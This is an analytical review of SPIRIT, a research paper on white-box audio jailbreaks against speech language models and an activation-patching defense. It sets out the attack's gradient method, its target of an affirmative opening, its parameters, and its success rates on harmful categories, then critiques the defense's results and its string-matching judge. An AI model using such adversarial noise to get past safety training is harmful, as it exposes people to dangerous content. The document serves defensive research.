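# SPIRIT: activation patching as a defense of speech language models against audio jailbreaks

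## Speech language models and the attack SPIRIT was built to stop

SPIRIT is a defense for speech language models, which take spoken input and answer in text or speech. It is meant to stop audio jailbreaks, which are recordings that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) describes both the defense and the attack used to test it. The two lead authors were doctoral students at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and the work began as a course project, according to MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025). Djanibekov and colleagues posted a first version in May 2025 and presented the final one that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

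SPIRIT defends the model without retraining it. While the model processes a recording, SPIRIT overwrites some of the model's internal values so that noise hidden in the audio no longer makes the model comply with harmful requests.

### From sound to answer

A speech language model has two main parts. An audio encoder turns the sound wave into numerical features, and a language model reads those features much as it would read a typed prompt. Write the recording as a list of amplitude values, a = (a₁, a₂, …, a_T), and the encoder's output as enc(a). The probability of a reply x is then

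P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, enc(a)),

where each xₜ is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that has started in one direction therefore tends to continue in it, and the attack relies on this.

The SPIRIT experiments use two open models from 2024, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-Omni. Both use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Whisper first converts sound into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Its largest version reads 30 seconds of spectrogram at a time and has 32 encoder layers, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). The encoder produces 50 feature vectors per second of sound, according to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025).

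The two models differ after the encoder. Qwen2-Audio answers in text. It passes the features to Qwen-7B, according to *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination in audio models. LLaMA-Omni uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, followed by a speech decoder that lets it also answer aloud, as the survey *WavChat* (2024) describes. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) notes that a user can hold a voice chat with Qwen2-Audio without typing anything. In that mode, the whole request reaches the language model through the encoder.

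*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers first train a language model on large amounts of general data, then add safety training to deter it from answering harmful questions. In this second stage, they typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then adjust it further using people's preferences between answers. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a suitable input can still overcome it.

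Sound gives an attacker more ways to find such an input than text does. Someone altering a typed prompt has to swap whole characters or tokens, and searching through possible swaps is slow because characters can't be changed gradually. A four-second recording at 16,000 samples a second holds 64,000 amplitude values, and an attacker can shift each of them by any small amount. If the path from sound wave to reply is differentiable, a single gradient computation shows which way to shift all 64,000 values. Peri and colleagues likewise argue that images, as continuous signals, are easier to attack than text.

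SPIRIT modifies the activations of individual neurons. A neuron combines its inputs using learned weights and outputs one number, its activation, at each position of the input. Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations recorded in another. Researchers have mostly used the technique to find which parts of a network produce a given behavior.

### The attack

Djanibekov and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. This attacker is a user who wants harmful content and makes the spoken request with text-to-speech software. The access is realistic for open models, since anyone can download the weights. The overall scenario is less realistic, because someone who holds the weights can run the model without a defense. It makes more sense as a stress test that shows what a very well-equipped attacker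 could do to a model protected only by its safety training.

The method is projected gradient descent, a standard attack on neural networks that Peri and colleagues had already applied to speech. The attacker chooses a target reply y and searches for an adversarial perturbation δ, a small change to the sound wave, that makes the model likely to produce it:

minimize L(F(a + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δₜ| ≤ ε for every sample t.

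Here F is the model and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives y a high probability. The bound ε is the most that any one audio sample may change. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio, moves every sample a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips any total change larger than ε back to ±ε. The underlying spoken request and the model's weights do not change.

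The target is an affirmative opening, the kind of phrase that begins a helpful answer, and contains no harmful content. The attacker does not have to know what the rest of the answer should say, because a model that has produced such an opening will usually generate the rest.

The update rule printed in the paper contains what looks like a slip. It reads

aᵢ₊₁ = Π{aᵢ + α · sgn(∇L)},

where Π is the clipping, α the step size and sgn keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. With a plus sign, the step raises the loss and makes the target reply less likely. That would suit an untargeted attack, in which the attacker only wants to drive the model away from its correct output. An attack aimed at a chosen reply has to subtract, and Peri and colleagues print nearly the same rule with a minus sign. The success rates leave little doubt that the experiments went downhill on the loss and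 that only the formula is wrong.

Djanibekov and colleagues took 246 English instructions in eight categories from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts. The percentages they report imply 30 to 33 requests per category, so a single request changes a category's rate by about three percentage points. They converted every request to speech in three synthetic voices. A male and a female voice came from the commercial service ElevenLabs, and a second female voice came from XTTSv2, an open text-to-speech model.

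The attack ran for at most 1,000 steps per recording, with ε set at 0.05. Smaller steps worked better than large ones, which tended to overshoot. To succeed on 80% of requests, the attack needed roughly 600 to 800 steps against Qwen2-Audio and 400 to 700 against LLaMA-Omni. It is slow because the optimization starts afresh for each recording. On two workstation graphics cards, one category took about a day for Qwen2-Audio and half a day for LLaMA-Omni.

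### How often it worked

The attack success rate, averaged over categories and voices, was 79.47% for Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% for LLaMA-Omni. The table gives the lowest and highest rate among the three voices for each category. Its last two columns show how many words Whisper got wrong when it transcribed the recordings, once with random noise added and once with the adversarial perturbation.

| Category | Attack success, Qwen2-Audio | Attack success, LLaMA-Omni | Word error rate, random noise (25/255) | Word error rate, attacked |
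|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 83–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Drugs | 74–77% | 87–100% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| Suicide | 80–97% | 83–100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| Hacking | 76–91% | 85–100% | 0.9% | 10.3% |
| Killing | 60–73% | 87–93% | 2.1% | 12.1% |
| Social violence | 81–88% | 91–97% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Finance | 70–83% | 77–87% | 0.9% | 9.2% |
| Firearms | 73–83% | 93–97% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The paper reports a 100% success rate on bomb-making requests against both models with the XTTSv2 voice, one of three tested. With the two ElevenLabs voices, the attack succeeded on 26 and 25 of 30 such requests against Qwen2-Audio, and on 29 and 28 against LLaMA-Omni. The lowest success rate in the experiment was 60%, for requests to Qwen2-Audio about killing someone.

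The XTTSv2 voice also had the highest average attack success rate on both models, 82.11% and 93.40%, compared with 76.00% and 89.05% for the male voice. Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that success can vary with the speaker. But one voice came from XTTSv2 and the other two from ElevenLabs, so the difference could equally be due to the software.

To show that the adversarial noise was responsible, the paper also reports tests without it. Attack success was 0% when the underlying text models received typed transcripts, when the speech models received clean recordings, and when they received recordings with random noise of up to 25/255 (about 0.1), which is about twice the limit on the adversarial perturbation. The paper calls the first text model "Qwen2LM", while other sources name Qwen-7B as the language model inside Qwen2-Audio, so it is not quite clear which model refused the transcripts.

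A second group, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), found nearly the same contrast for Qwen2-Audio in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* They ran a related attack with 520 AdvBench requests and used a language model to judge the answers. It classified 0.8% of answers to clean speech and 76.7% of answers to attacked speech as jailbroken. After comparing these judgments with human labels, they estimated that the model had missed some successful attacks and that the true rate under attack was closer to 87%.

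In the same study, by Chen and colleagues, the judge counted 41% of LLaMA-Omni's answers to clean speech as jailbroken, and 61% under attack. Djanibekov and colleagues, however, report that it refused every request without adversarial noise. The two studies used different recordings, requests and standards for a jailbreak. Djanibekov's team counts an affirmative reply as a jailbreak, while Chen's team had a model grade the responses. The papers don't contain enough information to tell which baseline is more accurate. If the higher one is, much of the 91.69% would reflect LLaMA-Omni's weak safety training rather than the adversarial noise, and the model would be a poor choice for measuring the noise's effect.

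Even for Qwen2-Audio, the clean baseline depends on how the user asks. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a different set of questions and got harmful answers in 28% of attempts without optimized noise. They spoke the question and typed an instruction to give detailed steps. The 0% baseline therefore applies to one way of making the requests and is not a general measure of the model's safety.

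### What a success contains

Djanibekov and colleagues define a sample as jailbroken when the model gives an affirmative response. Both models sometimes produce the requested content and then add a refusal. They count these answers as successful attacks, in line with earlier jailbreak research, which seems right because the model has already produced the harmful text. They take the pattern as a sign that the noise steers the first few tokens and that safety training takes hold again later. This would fit an attack that targets only the opening phrase, though nobody has tested it directly.

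The definition can also count a harmless response as a successful attack. In one of the paper's jailbroken examples, the model agrees to the request and then summarizes *The Great Gatsby*. The attack success rate is therefore a better measure of how often the noise stops the model from refusing than of how often the user gets a dangerous answer.

A separate measurement partly fills this gap. The team scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences among answers, and treated lower scores as a sign of greater harm. Qwen2-Audio averaged about −3.9 and LLaMA-Omni about −3.2, so LLaMA-Omni's answers were less harmful on average even though it was jailbroken more often. The team suggests that LLaMA-Omni's language model may lack the relevant knowledge or may be better at withholding it.

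### Whether anyone would hear the noise

Djanibekov and colleagues describe the perturbation as imperceptible, and MBZUAI, a little more cautiously, as "almost imperceptible". The evidence for either word is thin.

The bound ε limits amplitude, which is only loosely related to what people hear. If amplitudes run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a bound of 0.05 lets each sample change by up to 5% of the maximum. Chen and colleagues limited their perturbation to 0.01 and noted that even this attack has no explicit criterion for audibility. Peri and colleagues called their perturbations barely perceptible and measured the noise as 62 to 68 decibels weaker than the speech on average, which corresponds to an amplitude more than a thousand times smaller. The SPIRIT paper doesn't report this ratio, so its noise may have been well under the limit or close to it.

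The paper reports the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. Whisper got 6.0% to 16.7% of the words wrong in attacked recordings, depending on the category, compared with 0.3% to 4.0% in recordings with random noise at 25/255. The error rate reached a similar level, 5.9% to 21.0%, only with random noise at 50/255, about four times the bound on the adversarial perturbation. SPIRIT describes the attack's effect on intelligibility as minimal. Whisper did transcribe most words correctly, but the attack clearly caused errors, and they fell disproportionately on sensitive words. In several transcripts, Whisper replaced "bomb" with a similar-sounding word.

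These error rates, however, aren't a reliable measure of what a human listener would notice. The attack was optimized through an encoder that comes from Whisper, and Whisper also transcribed the audio. Noise optimized to mislead that encoder may well disrupt Whisper's transcription far more than a person's understanding, in which case the error rates overstate what a listener would notice. They could also understate it, because a person can hear a hiss and still make out every word.

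Only a listening test could settle the question, and the SPIRIT paper reports none. Such tests are rare in this field, and those that researchers do run can measure something else. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) played attacked recordings of a question about the weather to six listeners. All six recognized the sentence, but the researchers did not ask them whether they heard noise.

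Whether listeners can hear the noise matters less for the attack in *SPIRIT* than the word "imperceptible" suggests. The recording contains a harmful request spoken aloud, so a human reviewer would have reason to stop it even if the noise were inaudible. Dingeto's team hid its attack in an innocent question, where audible noise might be the only thing to make a listener suspicious.

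## How SPIRIT changes activations, and how many attacks it stopped

Djanibekov and colleagues based SPIRIT on the hypothesis that some neurons react to adversarial noise far more strongly than others, and that the attack changes the model's answer mainly through those neurons. If they are right, a defender could restore the refusal by correcting only those neurons, without much harm to the model's other abilities.

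The defense measures how strongly each neuron reacts to the noise, selects the most sensitive ones, and changes their activations while the model runs. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, places SPIRIT among the defenses that alter a model's internal states without further training. The most similar defenses in the survey use activation steering to push activations toward refusal. SPIRIT only tries to undo the noise's effect on the activations, and relies on the model's existing safety training to produce the refusal.

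### Finding the noise-sensitive neurons

The audio encoder and the language model are both stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. SPIRIT changes only the activations of MLP neurons. The team tested it in the encoder and the language model separately, and left combining the two for future work.

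For neuron i in layer l, let Aᵢˡ(xₙ) be the activation at position n when the model processes the clean input, and Aᵢˡ(xₙ + δₙ) the activation at the same position when it processes the attacked version. The neuron's sensitivity is the mean absolute difference over all L positions:

ΔAᵢˡ = (1/L) Σₙ |Aᵢˡ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢˡ(xₙ)|.

The noise does not change the length of the recording, so position n covers the same moment of sound in both runs. Taking absolute values keeps increases at some positions from canceling decreases at others.

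The defense then ranks the neurons by this score and selects the top k%. The team tried values of k from 0.1 to 20. Five percent of the neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model is probably more than 10,000. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) reports roughly 230,000 to 330,000 neurons in models with two to three billion parameters, and Qwen2-Audio's language model is larger.

The score doesn't account for a neuron's normal range. A neuron that usually sits near 50 and shifts by 1 outranks one that usually sits near 0.1 and shifts by 0.5, although the second has changed far more relative to its usual value. A large shift also doesn't prove that a neuron affects the answer. Testing that requires changing the neuron and seeing what the model does.

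### Three ways to change a neuron

Activation patching replaces the attacked activations with clean ones. SPIRIT takes the idea from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts. Meng's team disrupted a prompt with noise, then restored clean activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back the correct fact. SPIRIT uses patching to restore the model's original behavior when an attacker has added the noise.

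Bias addition adds a constant, here 1, to every selected activation. The method comes from Hiraoka and Inui, who studied why language models get stuck repeating themselves by activating and deactivating neurons linked to repetition.

Neuron pruning sets the selected activations to zero. Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots used pruning in 2024 for machine unlearning, which means removing particular abilities from a trained model.

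An invented example with three neurons and four positions shows how the methods differ.

| Neuron | Clean activations | Attacked activations | Absolute differences | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.3, 1.7, 2.1, 2.3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 |

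Neuron C has the largest activations, but neuron B's activations change the most. If the defense selects one neuron in three, it selects B and leaves A and C unchanged.

| Intervention | Activations of B | Mean distance from clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Activation patching | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 |
| Bias addition | 2.5, 1.2, 2.4, 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Neuron pruning | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

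Only patching returns B to its clean state. Pruning removes the noise from B along with whatever B encoded about the speech. Bias addition moves B further from its clean values. Adding the constant 1 to both the clean and the attacked activation doesn't change the difference between them, although Djanibekov and colleagues describe the constant as counteracting small perturbations. When bias addition stops an attack, a likelier reason is that it pushes the model into a state for which the attacker had not optimized the noise.

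### Running the defense without a clean recording

In practice, a defender receives a recording, doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it, and has no clean version to compare it with. SPIRIT therefore uses a denoised copy in its place. Tim Sainburg and colleagues published the denoising algorithm in 2020 in a study of animal vocalizations.

A denoiser leaves in some noise and removes some speech. In the example, patching might then give B the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, which are close but not equal to the clean values. When a recording is harmless, patching replaces correct activations with slightly wrong ones, so the defense can also affect ordinary use.

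The team puts the cost at triple the inference, plus the denoising. It gives no timings.

It is unclear from the paper whether SPIRIT ranks the neurons afresh for each recording or uses one fixed list. The formula compares a single input with its own attacked version, which suggests a fresh ranking. The amount of computation also suggests this. With a fixed list, patching would need only two runs of the model, one on the denoised copy to record activations and one on the incoming recording to overwrite them. A fresh ranking needs a run on each version to compare them, then a third run with the changes applied. Confirming this inference would require checking the team's released code.

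MBZUAI says that small values of k already bring most of the benefit and so limit the computing overhead. But if the overhead comes mainly from the extra runs, using a smaller k to change fewer neurons will reduce it very little.

### How many attacks it stopped

The team measured defense success rates only for Qwen2-Audio, using the 738 recordings from the attack experiment, three for each request. The undefended model scored 20.52%, which is the share of attacks that failed against it. The team calls the test set "jailbroken samples", but it must include failed attacks, because otherwise the baseline would be zero.

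Each defended rate corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 738. The last column of the table gives the number of attacks that still succeeded, calculated from the published percentages.

| Where and how | Top-k% | Defense success rate | Attacks still succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 20.52% | about 587 |
| Language model, patching | 5, 10, 20 | 96.34%, 98.51%, 99.05% | 27, 11, 7 |
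| Language model, bias addition | 5, 10, 20 | 68.43%, 88.21%, 97.43% | 233, 87, 19 |
| Language model, pruning | 5, 10, 20 | 60.16%, 73.44%, 90.38% | 294, 196, 71 |
| Audio encoder, patching | 5, 10, 20 | 99.32%, 99.86%, 99.86% | 5, 1, 1 |
| Audio encoder, bias addition | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 99.73%, 100%, 100% | 2, 0, 0 |
| Audio encoder, pruning | 5, 10, 20 | 99.59%, 100%, 100% | 3, 0, 0 |

In the language model, patching 5% of the neurons reduced the number of successful attacks from about 587 to 27, while pruning the same percentage only halved the number. If the attacks worked entirely through those neurons, pruning should have stopped nearly all of them. The clean activations used in patching therefore evidently contribute something more, presumably information about the request that helps the model recognize it as harmful.

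Differences among the highest rates mean little. Raising k from 10 to 20 in language-model patching changed the outcome for a net of four recordings. The paper also gives a spread for each rate, which is 3.14 percentage points without a defense and at most 0.62 with patching. The undefended model's spread matches the standard deviation across the three voices.

Wherever Djanibekov and colleagues report the same method at the same k in both the encoder and the language model, the encoder version stopped more attacks. This contradicts their statement that all the methods defend better in the language model. Qwen2-Audio does, however, handle ordinary audio better when the methods are applied in the language model.

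The encoder's high rates may be due more to the attack than to the choice of neurons. The attacker computed the noise in advance against the undefended model, and the noise reaches the language model only through the encoder's features, so almost any disturbance of those features could make the noise ineffective. That would explain why zeroing neurons in the encoder works as well as restoring them, while in the language model the choice of method matters a great deal.

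As a more direct test of the hypothesis, the team compared patching the top-k% with patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons, in both components. The sensitivity ranking gave an effective defense "much more quickly", meaning at smaller values of k. The paper shows the results as curves and does not state the size of the advantage. The ranking clearly helps, but this supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to, because the highest-ranked neurons are by definition the ones that changed most, so patching them removes more of the disturbance than patching a random set of equal size. A stricter test would compare sets of neurons that account for the same total change.

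### The tests used the true clean recordings

To measure defense success, the team patched in activations from the original clean recordings. It used denoised copies only when testing the model on ordinary audio. The stated reason was to avoid artifacts from an outside denoising tool. That makes sense for studying the mechanism, but a real defender never has the clean recording. The paper reports no defense success rate for patching from denoised audio, so the 96% to 99% success rate for patching in the language model doesn't show how well a deployable version of SPIRIT would work.

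Using the true recording also makes the task easier. In the team's tests, Qwen2-Audio refused every request in clean audio, so each clean activation comes from a run that ended in a refusal. The more of these activations the defense copies, the closer the model gets to repeating that run, which makes success at 20% less surprising. The result at 5% is more informative because most of the network is still processing the attacked sound.

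The deployable version may well be almost as effective. Denoising alone, where the model receives only the denoised copy, stopped about 99% of the attacks. But patching mixes activations from the denoised copy with activations from the attacked recording, and the paper does not report how often that mixture leads to a refusal.

The defense success rate "near 99%" in MBZUAI's article comes from patching with clean recordings, while the model's scores on ordinary audio come from patching with denoised ones. The article puts the two results side by side, as if a single system had achieved both.

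Two later comparisons of audio defenses did not test SPIRIT. Feng and colleagues describe it, but their experiments cover only an input filter and a defensive prompt. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AEGIS*, but did not include it when they compared their own defense with six others on Qwen2-Audio.

Even perfect patching can only restore the answer the model would have given to clean audio. This hardly matters for Qwen2-Audio, which refused nearly all the clean spoken requests. But if LLaMA-Omni complies with clean requests as often as Chen and colleagues found, it would still give many harmful answers after patching.

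### How the team decided that an answer was safe

Djanibekov and colleagues judged the answers by string matching. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it contained at least one of ten affirmative phrases, such as "Sure" and "The steps are", and none of eight phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Every other answer counted as safe.

SPIRIT adapts its string matching from *JailbreakEval*, a toolkit by Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), but handles unclear answers differently. String matching, as Ran and colleagues describe it, looks only for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack, even if the answer is gibberish. SPIRIT counts gibberish without an affirmative phrase as a failed attack.

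The SPIRIT paper calls the rates for bias addition "somewhat inflated" because of this problem. For example, adding 1 to 0.1% of the encoder's neurons gave a defense success rate of 99.73%, but it also left the model unable to transcribe most ordinary speech. Many of the answers counted as safe may therefore have come from a model that couldn't understand the question.

The rule also wrongly counts an answer as safe if it goes straight into harmful instructions without any of the ten opening phrases. It does the same for an answer that complies at length and then adds "I cannot", even though the team says elsewhere that it treats such answers as successful attacks. A harmful answer containing "As an example" would also pass as a refusal, because "As an" is on the refusal list and the rule checks for listed phrases anywhere in the text.

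Ran and colleagues compared eleven string-matching rules with human labels. Ten agreed with the labels in 59% to 62% of cases on one dataset and 72% to 75% on another. These figures don't directly apply to SPIRIT's rule, which works differently, and the SPIRIT paper doesn't report checking its rule against human judgment.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls string matching a weak proxy for actual compliance and compares six newer alternatives. The best of them agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on another. Errors of that size would exceed the differences among SPIRIT's highest rates, but they are much less likely to explain the 36-percentage-point gap between patching and pruning 5% of the language model's neurons.

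### Four examples from LLaMA-Omni

The paper reports no defense success rate for LLaMA-Omni, the model on which the attack worked more often. It includes four pairs of answers, from before and after the defense, and presents all four as successes. It doesn't specify which intervention produced the defended answers.

Only one pair of answers, to a request about hacking a bank, goes from compliance to a clear refusal. In another pair, about buying illegal drugs, the defended model begins to comply, gets stuck repeating a phrase, and then refuses.

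In the other two pairs, the original answer was already harmless. One request asked for a tutorial on making and distributing drugs, and the undefended model outlined how companies develop and market medicines. The defended model refused. The other request concerned taxes, and the undefended model described legal deductions and retirement accounts. The defended model repeated a few words about paying taxes and did not refuse. Its answer contains "Here is the" and no phrase from the refusal list, so the published rule would count it as a successful jailbreak.

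## The cost to ordinary use, compared with denoising and added noise

A defense could stop every attack by making the model useless, so Djanibekov and colleagues also measured how well Qwen2-Audio handled harmless audio with SPIRIT running. They compared SPIRIT with two simpler defenses, denoising and adding white noise, which change only the recording before the model receives it.

In these tests the team applied SPIRIT to every recording and patched in activations from denoised copies, as a real defender would have to.

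### Two defenses that change only the recording

White-noise addition, which comes from Peri and colleagues, adds a random value to every audio sample. They reasoned that the noise would drown out the finely tuned perturbation, while a good speech encoder would still recognize the words. They describe the method as a simplified form of randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input, rather than just one, and takes the most common answer.

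In their own tests, very faint noise stopped most attacks. Attacks on four models succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defense, but only 3% to 8% of the time once the team added noise 60 decibels weaker than the speech. They concluded that the noise had little effect on helpfulness. In their appendix, however, louder noise, 30 decibels below the speech, lowered the share of helpful answers from 81% to 69% in one model, from 79% to 71% in another and from 42% to 30% in a third. Each figure is based on only 100 questions, but the share fell in all three models.

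Djanibekov's team used much louder noise than Peri's team, setting its amplitude at 5/255, 15/255 and 25/255, or about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1. If the noise is spread evenly within those limits and the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, which is fairly loud, the noise is only about 19 decibels weaker than the speech at the lowest setting and 5 decibels weaker at the highest. Peri's team kept the noise at least 24 decibels weaker. SPIRIT's adversarial perturbation may also have been louder than the one Peri's team used, and so harder to drown out, but including some quieter noise settings would have made the comparison fairer.

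The denoiser comes from Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020), in *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, who needed to clean up animal recordings, some of them made outdoors. Their method, spectral gating, works as follows:

1. Measure the energy at each frequency and moment in a clip that contains only background noise.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the noise at each frequency, and use them to set a threshold.
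3. Measure the recording in the same way, and build a mask that mutes whatever falls below the threshold.
4. Smooth the mask across neighboring frequencies and moments, apply it, and convert the result back into sound.

For example, if the noise at 3,000 hertz averages −60 decibels with a standard deviation of 4, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would mute anything at that frequency quieter than −52 decibels. A defender doesn't have a separate clip of the attacker's noise, so they have to estimate the threshold some other way. The SPIRIT paper doesn't give the settings.

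The gate can remove the perturbation only where the speech is quiet, because speech loud enough to pass carries the perturbation with it. Denoising therefore probably works by breaking up the perturbation's pattern, without removing all of it. The gate also mutes quiet parts of the speech, such as a soft consonant or the end of a word. Djanibekov and colleagues say the denoiser harms ordinary use because it smooths the audio too much and removes useful acoustic cues. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

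### Three tests on harmless audio

AIR-Bench Chat (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has about 2,000 open-ended questions about audio clips. Of these, 800 concern speech, 400 everyday sounds, 400 music, and 400 mixtures of speech with sounds or music. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from text descriptions of the clips. It also grades the tested model's answers from 1 to 10 alongside the reference answers. It grades each pair twice, swapping the order, because the order can influence the grade. Djanibekov's team used a 10% subset, or about 200 questions.

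LibriSpeech consists of recordings of people reading books aloud. The model transcribes them and is scored by its word error rate. The test set has an easier part, "test-clean", and a harder one, "test-other".

*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a model can name the emotion in a line it hears. It contains about 13,000 lines from the television series *Friends*, each labeled with one of seven emotions, including "neutral".

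The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. Of the figures for patching, only the defense success rates come from the tests with true clean recordings.

| Defense | Defense success rate | Chat score | Word error, test-clean | Word error, test-other | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.52% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% | 27.36% |
| Denoising | 99.21% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% | 25.71% |
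| White noise, 5/255 | 97.63% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 24.71% |
| White noise, 15/255 | 98.64% | 5.47 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 19.54% |
| White noise, 25/255 | 95.92% | 5.25 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 15.59% |
| Encoder patching, k = 10 | 99.86% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% | 25.06% |
| Encoder patching, k = 20 | 99.86% | 6.33 | 2.86% | 6.27% | 24.02% |
| Language-model patching, k = 5 | 96.34% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% | 27.24% |
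| Language-model patching, k = 10 | 98.51% | 6.83 | 3.54% | 6.11% | 27.13% |
| Language-model patching, k = 20 | 99.05% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% | 26.55% |

### Denoising stopped as many attacks

Only about six of the 738 attacked recordings still jailbroke the model after denoising. Language-model patching let 7 to 27 through, even using the true clean recordings. Encoder patching let through about five fewer than denoising. Choosing SPIRIT over a denoiser therefore makes sense only if the model handles ordinary audio better with SPIRIT, and by enough to justify running the model three times instead of once.

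White noise stopped nearly as many attacks but did far more damage. Even the weakest noise nearly tripled the word error rate on test-clean and quadrupled it on test-other. The damage to spoken requests may be smaller. In the attack experiment, noise at 25/255 made Whisper miss at most 4% of the words in the synthetic requests, while Qwen2-Audio missed 28% on test-clean at the same amplitude. The models differ, and the audiobook recordings in test-clean may also be quieter, so the same noise covers more of the speech.

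The loudest noise also stopped the fewest attacks. One possible reason is that noise can make a model process a harmful request as a harmless one and answer "Sure", which the string-matching rule counts as a jailbreak. Peri's team avoided this problem by counting an answer as a jailbreak only if it was both unsafe and relevant to the question.

### Whether patching leaves the model's abilities intact

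Djanibekov and colleagues describe language-model patching as "fully preserving the model's original utility" on AIR-Bench and LibriSpeech. The chat scores are consistent with this, but the transcription results are not.

With patching, the team's preferred method, the word error rate on LibriSpeech test-clean rose from 2.64% to 3.15% at k = 5, or about five extra errors per thousand words. At k = 10 and k = 20 it reached 3.54% and 3.66%, worse than the denoiser's 3.40%, even though the team criticizes denoisers for degrading speech recognition. On test-other, patching beat the denoiser, though only narrowly at k = 20. The team also describes the results as consistent across values of k, but the error rate rises with k on both test sets. The abstract's word "negligible" fairly describes the increase at k = 5, but "fully preserving" is too strong.

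The chat scores also need some caution because they have no error bars. Patching in activations from a degraded copy should not improve a model, so the rise from 6.77 to 6.83 is probably chance. If the scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.14. Comparing defenses on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, so the half-point gap between denoising and language-model patching is probably real, but differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

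The choice of questions may also explain much of the gap. In the full benchmark, 60% of the clips contain sounds or music, and one sample question asks what melody is playing behind a man's voice. A denoiser that treats the music as noise removes the information needed to answer. That matters for an assistant meant to understand any kind of audio, but much less for one that only takes spoken requests. The team doesn't report scores by type of audio, which would show how much of the denoiser's loss comes from such questions.

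Bias addition in the encoder shows another weakness of the chat score. Changing just 0.1% of the neurons seemed to stop nearly every attack, but it raised the word error rate to 85.93% on test-clean and 90.68% on test-other. The chat score was still 5.97, slightly higher than with the weakest white noise, even though the model could transcribe most words with that noise. Either the model could still answer questions about audio that it couldn't transcribe, or GPT-4 gives middling grades to answers with little basis in the recording. In both cases, the chat score can drop by less than one point despite a very large loss.

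The emotion test is weak evidence of how much each defense harms ordinary use, because the undefended model had little accuracy to lose. It was right 27.36% of the time, whereas always answering "neutral" would be right 48% of the time, since 1,256 of the 2,610 lines in MELD's test set are neutral. The loudest white noise still lowered accuracy to 15.59%, close to the 14% expected from guessing at random among seven emotions. Language-model patching lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

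The team ran the same test on the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which lacks the later training to follow instructions. It scored 54.64% without a defense and 55.63% to 56.09% with language-model patching. Djanibekov and colleagues suggest that their methods may sometimes enhance the model, but with a test set this size, a gain of about one point could easily be chance. Patching the encoder reduced accuracy in both versions of the model, and bias addition there cut the base model's accuracy to 34.25%, so their statement that the proposed methods matched or beat the baseline doesn't hold for the encoder.

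### How the cost changes with k

As k grows, the chat score with encoder patching falls toward the 6.28 scored with denoising. It was 6.49 at k = 5, 6.41 at k = 10 and 6.33 at k = 20. With language-model patching, the score stayed at about 6.8.

The team doesn't explain the difference, but the model's structure suggests a possible reason. The language model receives the recording only through the encoder's features. As SPIRIT copies more encoder neurons from the denoised run, those features become more like those of a denoised recording, and the language model can't recover a background sound that they no longer contain. When SPIRIT patches the language model instead, the features still come from the original recording, and the attention layers, which SPIRIT doesn't modify, can still use them. If this inference is correct, language-model patching would also approach the denoiser's score at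 values of k well above 20, which the team didn't try.

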